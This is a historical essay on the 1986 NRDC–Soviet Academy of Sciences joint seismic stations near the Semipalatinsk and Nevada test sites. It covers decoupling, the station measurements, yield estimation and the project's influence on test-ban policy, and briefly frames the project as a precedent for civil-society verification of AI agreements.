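# The 1986 NRDC–Soviet Academy seismic stations as a precedent for civil-society verification of AI agreements

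## The 1986 agreement and the dispute it addressed

On 28 May 1986 a US environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to run seismic stations together near each country's main nuclear test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Nevada Test Site. Seismic stations record ground motion, including tremors from underground nuclear explosions. The two organisations wanted to show that each country could verify the other's compliance with a test ban by gathering and judging evidence. Some people now considering agreements on artificial intelligence between the United States and China treat the NRDC project as a precedent for starting verification work without waiting for governments.

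The Soviet Union had never before let foreigners monitor nuclear weapons activities on its soil, according to the newsletter of the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics and Society (1986), which printed the agreement in full. The American party was NRDC, a private organisation that spent much of its time suing the US government. NRDC had a physicist, Thomas Cochran, who had compiled public data books on nuclear weapons, but it had no seismologists. The Academy, by contrast, answered to the Soviet government and needed its consent to let anyone near Semipalatinsk.

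### Secret tests and oversized tests

The dispute over verification dated back to 1958, when British, American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a monitoring network that included stations on the territory of the state being monitored. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that when diplomats took over in October, the US delegation produced new data suggesting that the network needed more in-country stations, and asked whether a country might hide a test in a big hole. Washington also wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow would not accept the US demand for up to five visits a year, as von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues recall in *An appreciation* (2025). The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving underground tests of any size legal.

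The first limit on underground nuclear tests came in 1974 with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and the other negotiators had to leave the limit blank in their draft for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to fill in at their summit. The limit was a yield, or energy release, equivalent to 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. The two governments could not agree on a complete ban. A 1976 White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, reports that the United States had spent more than $300 million in a decade on telling explosions from earthquakes. The United States still thought some on-site inspection was necessary, and the Soviet Union still thought none was.

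This left seismologists with two separate jobs, detecting tests and estimating their yield. A comprehensive test ban forbids all nuclear test explosions, so the monitor has to notice very small blasts and tell them from earthquakes and quarry blasts, but their exact size hardly matters. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, both sides may know that a test took place and still argue over whether its yield was 140 or 200 kilotons.

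Most of the accusations in the 1980s were about yield. Seismologists estimate yield from the size of the waves at distant stations, but the rock along the way absorbs some of the energy. The upper mantle under Semipalatinsk absorbs less than the mantle under Nevada, so a Soviet test produces larger waves at distant stations than an American test of the same yield. The US government had charged the Soviet Union with breaking the 150-kiloton limit, and Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, attributed the charge to a failure to correct properly for this difference. The Reagan administration preferred to settle such questions with CORRTEX, which estimates yield from a cable buried close to an announced explosion. CORRTEX cannot help find a secret test, because the monitor has to know in advance where to put the cable.

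The NRDC project was mainly about detection. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (November 1986) states that the project's purpose was to show that verification is not an obstacle to a moratorium or ban, and lists better yield estimates as another expected result.

Test-ban opponents' best technical argument on detection was that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The pressure on the cavity wall is much lower than it would be on rock packed tightly around the bomb, so less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling, and the size of the effect was disputed for decades. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) say that opponents of a ban claimed a factor of 300, which they call exaggerated. Some experimental results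 support their view. *The Soviet–American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, a Russian history by Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), compares the theory with Sterling, a US test held in a Mississippi salt formation in 1966. Theory had predicted a reduction by a factor of about 200, but the instruments measured about 60 at frequencies of 1 to 2 hertz, and less at 10 to 30 hertz. A larger Soviet experiment in 1976, of about 8 kilotons in a cavity some 38 metres in radius, gave a factor of about 30.

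If signal strength rises in proportion to yield, even sixtyfold muffling makes a one-kiloton test look like a blast of about 17 tons in solid rock. But muffling is weaker at high frequencies, so monitors would have a better chance of detecting such a test if their instruments were close enough to record those frequencies well. Cochran reported that the seismologists Jack Evernden, Charles Archambeau and Edward Cranswick argued in May 1986 that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even against a fully decoupled shot. Their model assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet enough sites and that waves of 30 to 40 hertz travelled well through its rock. US seismologists had never been able to study the area around Semipalatinsk from nearby, so stations there would test these assumptions as well as serve as a political gesture. They would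 not be a working verification system, because three stations around a known test site cannot rule out a small test thousands of kilometres away. The Forum on Physics and Society presented them only as a prototype for a national network.

### From the moratorium to the Moscow workshop

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, halted Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August of that year, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. The moratorium was due to expire at the end of 1985, but Gorbachev extended it repeatedly. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported the last extension, to 1 January 1987. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. During the moratorium, Moscow had an obvious interest in having a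 credible observer confirm that it was not testing.

Evgeny Velikhov saw this early. He was a fusion physicist, a vice president of the Academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev. At a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, he suggested to von Hippel that a non-governmental group should set up a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, with money from private donors. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. This turned out to be quite wrong. (Von Hippel's article of 1989 puts the conversation in September 1985. His later accounts say October, which fits Bohr's birthday on the 7th and the recollection that the moratorium was two months old.)

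Several people in the West were working on similar plans. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, commissioned Archambeau, of the University of Colorado, to design a system that could verify a moratorium if both countries joined one. He proposed clusters of stations around the test sites. Evernden, at the US Geological Survey, wanted to expand an existing scientific agreement with the Soviet Academy to collect data for a network that could monitor compliance with a one-kiloton limit.

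Cochran came to the idea another way. His oral history, *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts* (Cochran, 2026), describes how he tried to count the secret tests in Nevada using a graph from a weapons-laboratory paper on muffling explosions. He thought that seismic stations outside the test site's fence could detect the small tests, but that nobody would fund monitoring of the American side alone because it would look like a favour to the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev and showed them to Vitaly Churkin, a young counsellor at the Soviet embassy. Churkin insisted on adding a call for Reagan to join the moratorium, which Cochran believes made the plan fail. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists then invited Cochran to a March meeting with Soviet scientists at Airlie House in Virginia,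 where the idea was well received.

Judging by the dates, Velikhov and Cochran seem to have arrived at the idea separately. Von Hippel suggested in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that a member of the Soviet delegation might have passed Cochran's idea to Velikhov. That could explain why Velikhov was receptive in the spring of 1986, but not what he said in Copenhagen, months before Cochran drafted his letters.

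In April, von Hippel went to Moscow with the parliamentarians. Their meeting with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was so ceremonial that von Hippel could not tell whether it had achieved anything, so he suggested that they also see Velikhov. Velikhov began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" and by the end of the meeting they had agreed to hold a workshop the next month.

The meeting took place on 22 and 23 May. Von Hippel says NRDC's proposal won because NRDC could commit itself immediately, whereas the parliamentarians' system needed Reagan to join the moratorium and Evernden's plan needed US government support. The project drew on all three proposals. Von Hippel credits Evernden with the basis of the station design, and Archambeau, whom the parliamentarians had recruited, became scientific director. NRDC handled fundraising and administration.

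Velikhov sent the Americans to Leningrad for a couple of days while he sought approval. When they came back, he told them to draft an agreement with his staff that afternoon, to be signed at seven that evening. He signed for the Academy, and Adrian DeWind, a New York lawyer who chaired NRDC's board, signed for NRDC. Later accounts describe a deal made over a weekend, but the date in NRDC's status report, 28 May, was a Wednesday.

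### The terms

The one-page agreement provides for three stations adjacent to each test site, six in all, which the two organisations would staff and operate jointly, "subject to issuance of the necessary visas". NRDC was to supply all the equipment. The Academy would pay for its own share if US regulations allowed, and otherwise NRDC would pay for that too. Each side would pay for its people's travel to the other country, and the host would cover their costs once they arrived. Work was to begin before the end of June if possible, and the agreement depended on NRDC confirming its funding within 21 days.

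The obligations were less even in practice than on paper. The Soviet side had promised to let the Americans in even if Washington kept the Soviet scientists out, according to a Science magazine report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* (1986). Without that concession, the Reagan administration could have stopped the stations in Kazakhstan by denying the Soviet scientists visas.

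The agreement itself sets no term. The one-year trial that most accounts describe comes from a second document, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and NRDC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1986), which Velikhov and Cochran signed on 5 July. It provides for one year of recordings, not counting interruptions, and allows an extension by mutual consent.

### Six weeks to the first station

NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, just inside its deadline. That figure is Cochran's from 1987, and it is probably more reliable than his 2026 recollection of leaving a single meeting of funders with half a million dollars from each of three foundations. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) lists the main donors: the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia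 Foundation and an anonymous donor. By November NRDC put its first-year costs at $2.4 million, more than twice what it had initially raised.

Archambeau persuaded Jonathan Berger and James Brune, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, to equip and send a team at very short notice. Scripps lent most of the first instruments. Berger had already made seismic measurements in the Soviet Union, and Brune had recorded nuclear tests in Nevada. Berger distanced himself from NRDC's aims. "I don't have a political ax to grind," he told the Los Angeles Times, adding that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons. The Academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth carried out the Soviet side of the work, with Mikhail Gokhberg managing the project and Igor Nersesov leading the field team.

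NRDC did not need Washington's permission to sign, but DeWind worried about how the administration would react. Before the workshop, he and Cochran briefed John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, whom DeWind knew. Whitehead replied with a short letter asking them to keep US policy in mind, and they took the lack of a refusal as permission. The equipment did need a licence for export to a communist country. The Commerce Department approved it, as Physics Today reported in *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987), and Cochran says this took little more than a week. DeWind's connections in the administration helped with the licence, and also when the project wanted to put stations on federal land in Nevada. The Soviet seismologists needed visas from the State Department, which attached conditions that kept them away from the Nevada stations until 1988.

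The Soviet government had to let foreign scientists and their instruments into a region near a closed military site, and this was the harder permission to get. The defence ministry and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons complex, both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. Cochran said in 1987 that Velikhov had approval for the basic idea by 28 May. In 2026, Cochran said that Velikhov had invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed, and that he never got them all. Both accounts could be true if Velikhov had an informal yes from someone senior in May. That would also explain why he urged the Americans to come back within a month, while he still had the chance.

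They landed in Moscow at the start of July with 20 tons of equipment and found that Velikhov was in hospital and they had no permission to travel further. The memorandum of 5 July allowed them to proceed. It set the one-year term and stated that recording nuclear weapons tests was "not necessary" to the research. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes this as a promise to switch the monitors off if Soviet testing resumed, made to satisfy the military. The wording contains no such promise, and Physics Today reported that the negotiators had left the question of recording during tests unresolved. The memorandum was enough for the moment because there were no Soviet tests to record.

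The team went on to Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the test site, and set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), which gave formal Soviet permission, is also dated 9 July. By the next day the instruments were picking up small earthquakes.

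## What the stations measured

By the end of August 1986 the two teams had three stations running, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. The first instruments were portable surface seismometers with battery-powered recorders that started when the ground moved. Pairs of American seismologists took turns operating them with Soviet colleagues, and the teams also used them to look for quiet sites for better equipment. On 21 July the Karkaralinsk instruments recorded a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 kilometres away. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, the signal was clear up to at least 30 hertz, the highest frequency the recorder's filter let through.

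The second set of equipment cost more than $600,000. At each site Soviet crews drilled a hole 20 centimetres wide and 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, for a high-frequency sensor that a Texas company had built to order. More seismometers stood in a buried vault at the top of the hole. The system took 250 readings a second and covered ground motion ranging from 100 vibrations a second to single oscillations lasting most of an hour. The crews finished the buildings by early November, but the teams were still installing and calibrating the instruments in the spring of 1987. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then, so the best equipment was not ready until after the moratorium.

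### Quiet rock and high frequencies

Modern seismometers can detect motions much smaller than the ground's constant trembling from wind, ocean waves and traffic, so whether a station detects a small explosion depends on how far the signal stands out from this noise. Putting the seismometer in a deep hole helps because wind shakes the surface more than the rock below.

Explosions are easier to detect at high frequencies, where there is little natural noise and muffling is less effective. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, estimated in its *Executive Summary* that full muffling reduces the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only 7 to 10 at high ones. It also included a Norwegian recording of a Soviet test of about half a kiloton, set off about a minute after the waves of a large earthquake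 began to arrive. The test is obvious in the high-frequency trace but can't be seen in the low-frequency one.

The drawback of high frequencies is that rock absorbs them faster. The fraction of a wave's amplitude that survives absorption is exp(−πft/Q), where f is the frequency, t is the travel time and Q is higher for rock that absorbs less. *An evaluation of seismic decoupling and underground nuclear test monitoring* (Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick, 1986) puts Q at about 9,000 for the fastest waves in old, stable regions and about 1,000 in geologically active ones. A 30-hertz wave travelling for 30 seconds, or about 240 kilometres, would therefore keep 73% of its amplitude in stable rock and 6% in active rock.

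The Kazakh sites were only moderately quiet. *Studies of High-Frequency Seismic Noise in Eastern Kazakhstan* (Berger, Eissler and colleagues, 1988) reported noise 10 to 20 decibels higher, or three to ten times greater in amplitude, than at Lajitas in Texas, an exceptionally quiet site. Above 20 hertz, the boreholes at two of the sites were about 10 decibels quieter than the surface. At Karasu, where the terrain is exposed, the difference was 15 to 20 decibels over most of the useful range.

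The equipment also limited the measurements. Israelsson, Suteau-Henson and Ryall (1990), in *Analysis of High Frequency Seismic Data*, compared Karkaralinsk with an array in Norway for the Pentagon's research agency. They found noise peaks that probably came from the instruments and recorders and could hide very weak signals.

### Switched off for each test

When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet government insisted on shutting the stations down around each test. A military official flew to each station a few days beforehand, and the staff switched off and sealed the instruments. The official was supposed to return the day after the test to let them restart, but visiting all three stations took much longer. Cochran said in April that the stations had been down about half the time since the rule began.

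Faster restarts would have reduced the lost recording time, but the tests were frequent. The *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* lists 16 underground tests at Semipalatinsk in 1987, about one every 19 days from late February. If each test had closed the stations for five days, with no delays or overlaps, they would still have lost about a quarter of their recording time.

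Cochran replied that the project was mainly meant to demonstrate technology for verifying the absence of secret tests, so it did not need to record the declared ones. He also pointed out that Moscow had never announced its tests before, and NRDC was now getting formal notice of them.

Shutting the stations down during declared Soviet tests mostly did not limit what they could show about detection. Seismologists can learn how noisy a site is and how well waves travel through the region from earthquakes, quarry blasts and chemical explosions. Under a comprehensive ban there would be no declared tests, and so no reason to shut the stations down. But while the shutdown rule was in force, the stations could not have served as real monitors, because the Soviet Union could have set off a small extra test while the instruments were sealed for a declared one, leaving only distant stations to notice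 it.

The rule also kept the project from collecting data it wanted. Seismologists need close-range recordings of both nuclear explosions and quarry blasts to tell them apart. They also need recordings of Soviet tests of known size to work out how yield relates to signal strength at Semipalatinsk. NRDC had listed better yield estimates among the results it expected.

### Three explosions in September 1987

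With no nuclear tests to record, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet counterparts set off three large chemical explosions in the region in the first week of September 1987. Cochran (1989), in a chapter of *New Technologies and the Arms Race*, writes that they wanted to show how sensitive the stations were, study how well high-frequency waves travelled, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), citing the Soviet news agency Tass, reported that three US congressmen watched a 10-ton explosion.

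The peer-reviewed results are in Given, Tarasov and colleagues (1990), *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR*. The stations recorded buried charges of 10, 20 and 10 tons from 156 to 637 kilometres away. At best, compressional waves travelling through the crust reached 400 times the noise level, and the Lg wave, which the crust traps and guides over long distances, reached 200 times. Signals were clearest between 4 and 8 hertz, but about 250 kilometres away they were still twice the noise level at about 50 hertz, and at more than 600 kilometres the Lg wave was twice the noise level at about 14 hertz. One 10-ton shot shows up plainly on a record from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

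A similar experiment in Nevada produced much weaker signals above 1 hertz. The background noise was about the same, so the rock probably caused the difference. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, wrote that in practice a 10-ton explosion could be reliably detected at 650 kilometres in the Soviet Union and 300 kilometres in the United States.

The 10-ton figure helps in judging the muffling argument. If a cavity weakens the signal 70 times, and chemical and nuclear charges behave alike, a fully muffled test of 700 tons gives the same signal as 10 tons in solid rock, and one of 1.4 kilotons the same as 20 tons. A station within about 600 kilometres would have recorded a readable signal from either, at least in this part of Kazakhstan. The signal would have been stronger at high frequencies, where muffling is weaker. However, the seismologists knew when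 and where to look, and someone monitoring for secret tests would not.

These results also bear on how many stations a ban would need. The 40-station figure that Cochran quoted appears in the 1986 paper by Evernden and colleagues, but they claimed less for it than he reported. They calculated that several stations at once would detect a fully muffled one-kiloton explosion at any site suitable for muffling. They inferred that the network could also identify it as an explosion, based on how well their theory had worked for lower frequencies.

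The Kazakh data showed that high-frequency waves traveled well through the region, as the calculation assumed. But the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that experts still disagreed on how far they could extrapolate from the area near the test site to the rest of the Soviet Union.

The evidence on identification was worse. The charges of September 1987 registered at magnitudes of about 2.8 to 3.3, the same size as many small earthquakes and mining blasts. Evernden and colleagues relied partly on a theory that, above a certain frequency, an earthquake's waves weaken with the cube of frequency and an explosion's with the square. Between 3 and 30 hertz, the earthquake's signal would drop by a factor of 1,000 and the explosion's by only 100, so a monitor could tell them apart by their strength at 30 hertz.

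James Brune, who helped lead the project's American field teams, and other seismologists tested this on real recordings. In their paper, reprinted in Priestley (1990), *Propagation of Regional Phases in the Basin and Range*, they found that earthquakes behaved more like the square than the cube. The explosions varied a lot, and many weakened faster than the theory predicted. They concluded that a monitor would probably also have to look at the shape of the pulse.

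Mining blasts caused a different problem. Mines often fire a row of charges a fraction of a second apart, which can leave a regular pattern in the frequencies of the seismic signal. Israelsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from Norway and the NRDC stations, and found it for some mines but not for many others.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no convincing evidence that anyone could confidently identify fully muffled explosions below 1 or 2 kilotons. Most experts thought that a good network inside the Soviet Union, with treaty rules to restrict muffling, could monitor a limit of around 5 kilotons, though individual opinions ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons.

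Detection of unmuffled tests was hardly in doubt even before the project. On 11 July 1985 the Norwegian array recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times the noise. Soviet seismologists had also been making digital recordings in Kazakhstan since the 1970s. The NRDC project gave Western scientists high-frequency recordings from close to the test site, including some of explosions whose size they knew. These recordings were most useful for the muffled tests that a distant array might miss.

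### Estimating yield

The project added less to the argument over whether Soviet tests were above 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first average the size of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, which is a logarithmic measure. Then they convert it to kilotons with a formula, which van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give as:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

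A and B come from explosions of known yield, here American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US government kept its own values for A and B secret. The bias correction adjusts for test sites where the rock absorbs more or less energy than the rock under Nevada.

LONGSHOT, a US test on an Alaskan island in 1965, had an announced yield of 80 kilotons. Applying the Nevada formula to its magnitude gives 300 kilotons, 3.75 times too much. An error of that size would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 560 kilotons. The correction for Kazakhstan goes in the same direction as the one for Alaska but differs in size.

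If the correction is too small, Soviet tests still look larger than they were. In 1977 the scientific panel of the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating any test. If that means half in units of magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale, LONGSHOT's overestimate by a factor of 3.75 would fall only to its square root, about 1.9, and a 150-kiloton test would still look like 290 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine trace the US accusations of Soviet cheating to the panel's choice.

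Seismic estimates have random error as well as bias. US officials described them as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. More than half would fall between 118 and 190. Some tests at the limit will therefore appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests that appeared to do so, depending on the method, and about as many American tests. A country could not rely on this error to cheat, because a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of appearing to be 600 or more.

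Seismologists can reduce random error by combining methods whose errors are independent. They can estimate yield from the P waves that pass through the deep Earth, from waves that roll along its surface, and from Lg waves. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is F = exp(ln K / √Z). With K = 2:

| Methods combined | Uncertainty factor | 95% range for a 150-kiloton test |
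|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75–300 kilotons |
| 2 | 1.6 | 92–245 kilotons |
| 3 | 1.5 | 101–224 kilotons |

Combining methods does not remove a bias they share. To correct it, seismologists need tests of known yield at the site itself. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that such calibration could reduce the uncertainty at Semipalatinsk to a factor of about 1.3, as low as in Nevada.

Most of this work did not depend on the NRDC stations. The bias had been apparent since LONGSHOT. *Magnitudes of Large Semipalatinsk Explosions using P Coda and Lg Measurements* (Ringdal and Hokland, 1987) used recordings from a Norwegian array that had been running since 1970. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) combined three methods using stations outside the Soviet Union. When a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests in 1989, van der Vink and Paine could compare four of them with Lg waves recorded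 in Norway, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3. Nearby stations do matter for tests well below the limit, because under about 50 kilotons only stations inside the Soviet Union and within 2,000 kilometres of the test site can reliably record good Lg waves.

Cochran planned to improve the bias correction despite the shutdowns. The stations in Kazakhstan could record American tests, whose yields the US government knew. A wave loses the same share of its energy going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as coming back, so these recordings would show how much to correct yield estimates for Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. In April 1987 he said that the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance. Three years later, when he presented the evidence to the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990), he cited statistical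 studies of past tests, yields that Moscow had disclosed, and measurements of a 1988 Soviet test, but not the project's recordings from 1986 and 1987.

The 1988 test was part of the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each government's team measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. The NRDC project's permanent instruments had left Kazakhstan in late 1987, but American and Soviet seismologists used NRDC money to put new ones in the old vaults, and this time they recorded the test. Priestley and colleagues estimated the yield from the Lg waves, getting 118 kilotons with one published formula and 148 with another. Both formulas were based on Nevada tests. The measured yield could have shown which estimate was closer, but the US government was still keeping it secret in 1990.

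## Whether the project changed government policy

The people who ran the NRDC project believe it helped end nuclear testing. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write that the Soviet display of openness had "a dramatic impact" in the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to halt American tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped. Supporters needed six more years to find the votes in the Senate. The law they passed stopped US testing and required negotiations on a comprehensive ban, which produced the 1996 treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* credits NRDC with a second effect, prompting the two governments to hold their own monitoring experiments, after which the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990 by 98 votes to 0.

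On the other reading, governments made the decisions that mattered. The Soviet leadership allowed the stations because they helped its campaign for a test ban, and the Reagan administration obstructed them because it wanted to keep testing. Testing stopped when the Cold War ended. The project's influence is fairly easy to find in Moscow, in Congress and among seismologists, but much harder to find in the White House.

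### Permission from Moscow

Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who attended the May 1986 Moscow workshop, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Velikhov signed the agreement without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) reports that Gorbachev then had Velikhov brief the Politburo, where many members disliked such one-sided openness. When Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project go ahead, Velikhov replied that the Americans were "already here". If this account is right, the project may have survived because NRDC moved quickly.

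The Central Committee's resolution supports only part of this story. It is dated 9 July 1986, five days after the Americans landed in Moscow, but it accepted the recommendations of a memo that six senior officials had written on 25 June. The six included Shevardnadze, the defence minister Sergei Sokolov, and Efim Slavsky, who ran the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Sokolov's and Slavsky's ministries had opposed monitoring agreements with the United States, so someone had apparently won them over or overruled them within four weeks of the signing. The Americans' presence may have settled a last argument, but approval was well under way before they arrived.

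The Committee also told its propaganda department to arrange an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and a television report from a seismic station, with the American scientists on camera. It told the foreign ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the agreement, and it put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. In public, Velikhov described the project as more independent of the government. *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (1986), in New Zealand's The Press, reported him as saying that the authorities had let Soviet scientists cooperate with the Americans independently, and that the project was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed joint action.

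The Soviet government had been willing to accept an American station once before. According to Van der Vink and Paine, the US delegation to the test-ban talks proposed one at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979. The Soviet side agreed a few months later, but by then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the United States withdrew the offer because of new controls on technology exports.

Historians who have studied the scientists' role mostly credit them with influence on the Soviet side. Matthew Evangelista, who used the archives of the Central Committee, the Academy and the foreign ministry for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues in *The paradox of state strength* that a transnational community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing. He also finds that after 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, such advocates had more freedom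 to promote their ideas but less effect. This fits what happened in 1986, when one adviser with access to Gorbachev could get a decision in weeks. Amramina and Pilipenko cite Kai-Henrik Barth's *Catalysts of Change* (2006) for the view that Gorbachev used the project to show Washington that he was serious about arms control. (The Arms Control Wonk article recommends both histories, along with Philip Schrag's *Listening for the Bomb* of 1989.)

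The project contributed to how Gorbachev pursued his test-ban policy but did not cause the policy, since he had stopped Soviet tests almost ten months before the agreement. Foreign seismologists would probably not have been in Kazakhstan in the summer of 1986 without a private American group ready to go at once.

### The House vote

In 1986 Paine worked for Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts. He helped devise a limit on American testing that depended on Soviet restraint, so that opponents could not call it unilateral disarmament. Shortly before the House voted on the limit, he set up a display in the lobby members crossed to enter the chamber, showing them information about the Kazakh stations. Markey also showed the House the project's first seismogram. On 8 August the House approved the limit by 234 votes to 155. Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote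 726* gives the limit's length as one year, while the League of Conservation Voters' *1986 Scorecard Vote* (1986) gives nine months.

The House had wanted test-ban talks before the NRDC project existed. On 26 February it voted 268 to 148 for a non-binding resolution urging Reagan to resume them (Los Angeles Times, *The House : Test-Ban Treaty*). The Senate had adopted a similar measure two years earlier. According to the League, the binding vote in August came about because Reagan had ignored the non-binding ones.

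The project probably contributed to the August result, since its supporters showed members the evidence just as they voted. It is doubtful that the project decided the result, because about 40 members would have had to switch sides to defeat the measure. The later votes also suggest that better seismic data persuaded few members. The margin for a 1-kiloton limit fell from 79 votes in 1986 to 47 in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*, and to 28 in April 1988, according to Voteview. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in the meantime, which may explain some of the fall.

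The House vote won a concession from the White House. On 10 October 1986, while Reagan was in Reykjavik to meet Gorbachev, his spokesman announced a compromise with Congress in a statement held by the Reagan Library. Reagan would ask the next Congress to approve the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, even if Moscow had not yet accepted better verification. In that case, a reservation would keep the treaty from taking effect until the United States could verify it. After ratification, he would propose immediate talks on limiting and ultimately ending tests, alongside a programme to reduce and eliminate nuclear weapons.

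Reagan gave up less than Paine implies by calling this a capitulation. In a statement on 14 March, more than two months before the NRDC agreement, Reagan had offered to move towards ratification if the Soviet Union accepted a verification system that included CORRTEX. The compromise added a timetable and a promise of later talks, but kept his preferred order of steps.

### The administration's case for testing

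In *Letter to Senate Majority Leader Robert Dole*, Reagan (1986) argued that the United States and its allies depended on nuclear deterrence, and that limited testing kept the weapons safe, reliable and effective. He accepted a comprehensive ban as a long-term goal, but first he wanted deep arms reductions, much better verification, a greater balance in conventional forces, and a world in which nuclear deterrence was less essential. He also pointed to a pattern of Soviet violations of arms control agreements, a complaint that had some basis. The Arms Control Wonk article, which is sympathetic to NRDC, rejects the charge about testing but says that the Soviet Union cheated blatantly on its treaties on missile defence and biological weapons.

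Verification was only one of Reagan's conditions for a test ban, and even perfect seismic monitoring would have left the others unmet. In a statement on 9 November 1987, he said that a credible deterrent "requires nuclear testing" for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that this unwillingness to stop testing was the main obstacle to a ban, and that officials exaggerated the weaknesses of seismic monitoring to avoid defending continued testing directly. Both authors had a stake in the argument. When they published it in 1993, Paine worked for NRDC and van der Vink worked for IRIS, a consortium of American universities that was setting up seismic stations in the former Soviet Union. However, much of their evidence comes from officials' own statements to Congress.

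One example is the factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates. In early 1987 Robert Barker, who led the US side in the testing negotiations, told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Pentagon also testified that the Soviet Union could at least occasionally conduct tests of 300 to 450 kilotons without being caught. This treated the outer edge of the error range as an opportunity to cheat, although a 300-kiloton test would rarely have passed as legal. Given that uncertainty, a 450-kiloton test had about one chance in 1,000 of passing, and two 300-kiloton tests had about one chance in 1,600 of both passing if their errors were independent.

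William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went further in June 1988. He told a House committee that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for saying "it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty", although an inability to prove compliance is not evidence of a violation. The government softened the charge only in February 1990.

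Officials were more generous to CORRTEX, predicting from four experiments in Nevada that it would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The prediction applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock that the United States had already tested in, but officials often left out the condition about rock. CORRTEX estimates an explosion's yield by measuring how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole about ten metres away. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in that distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

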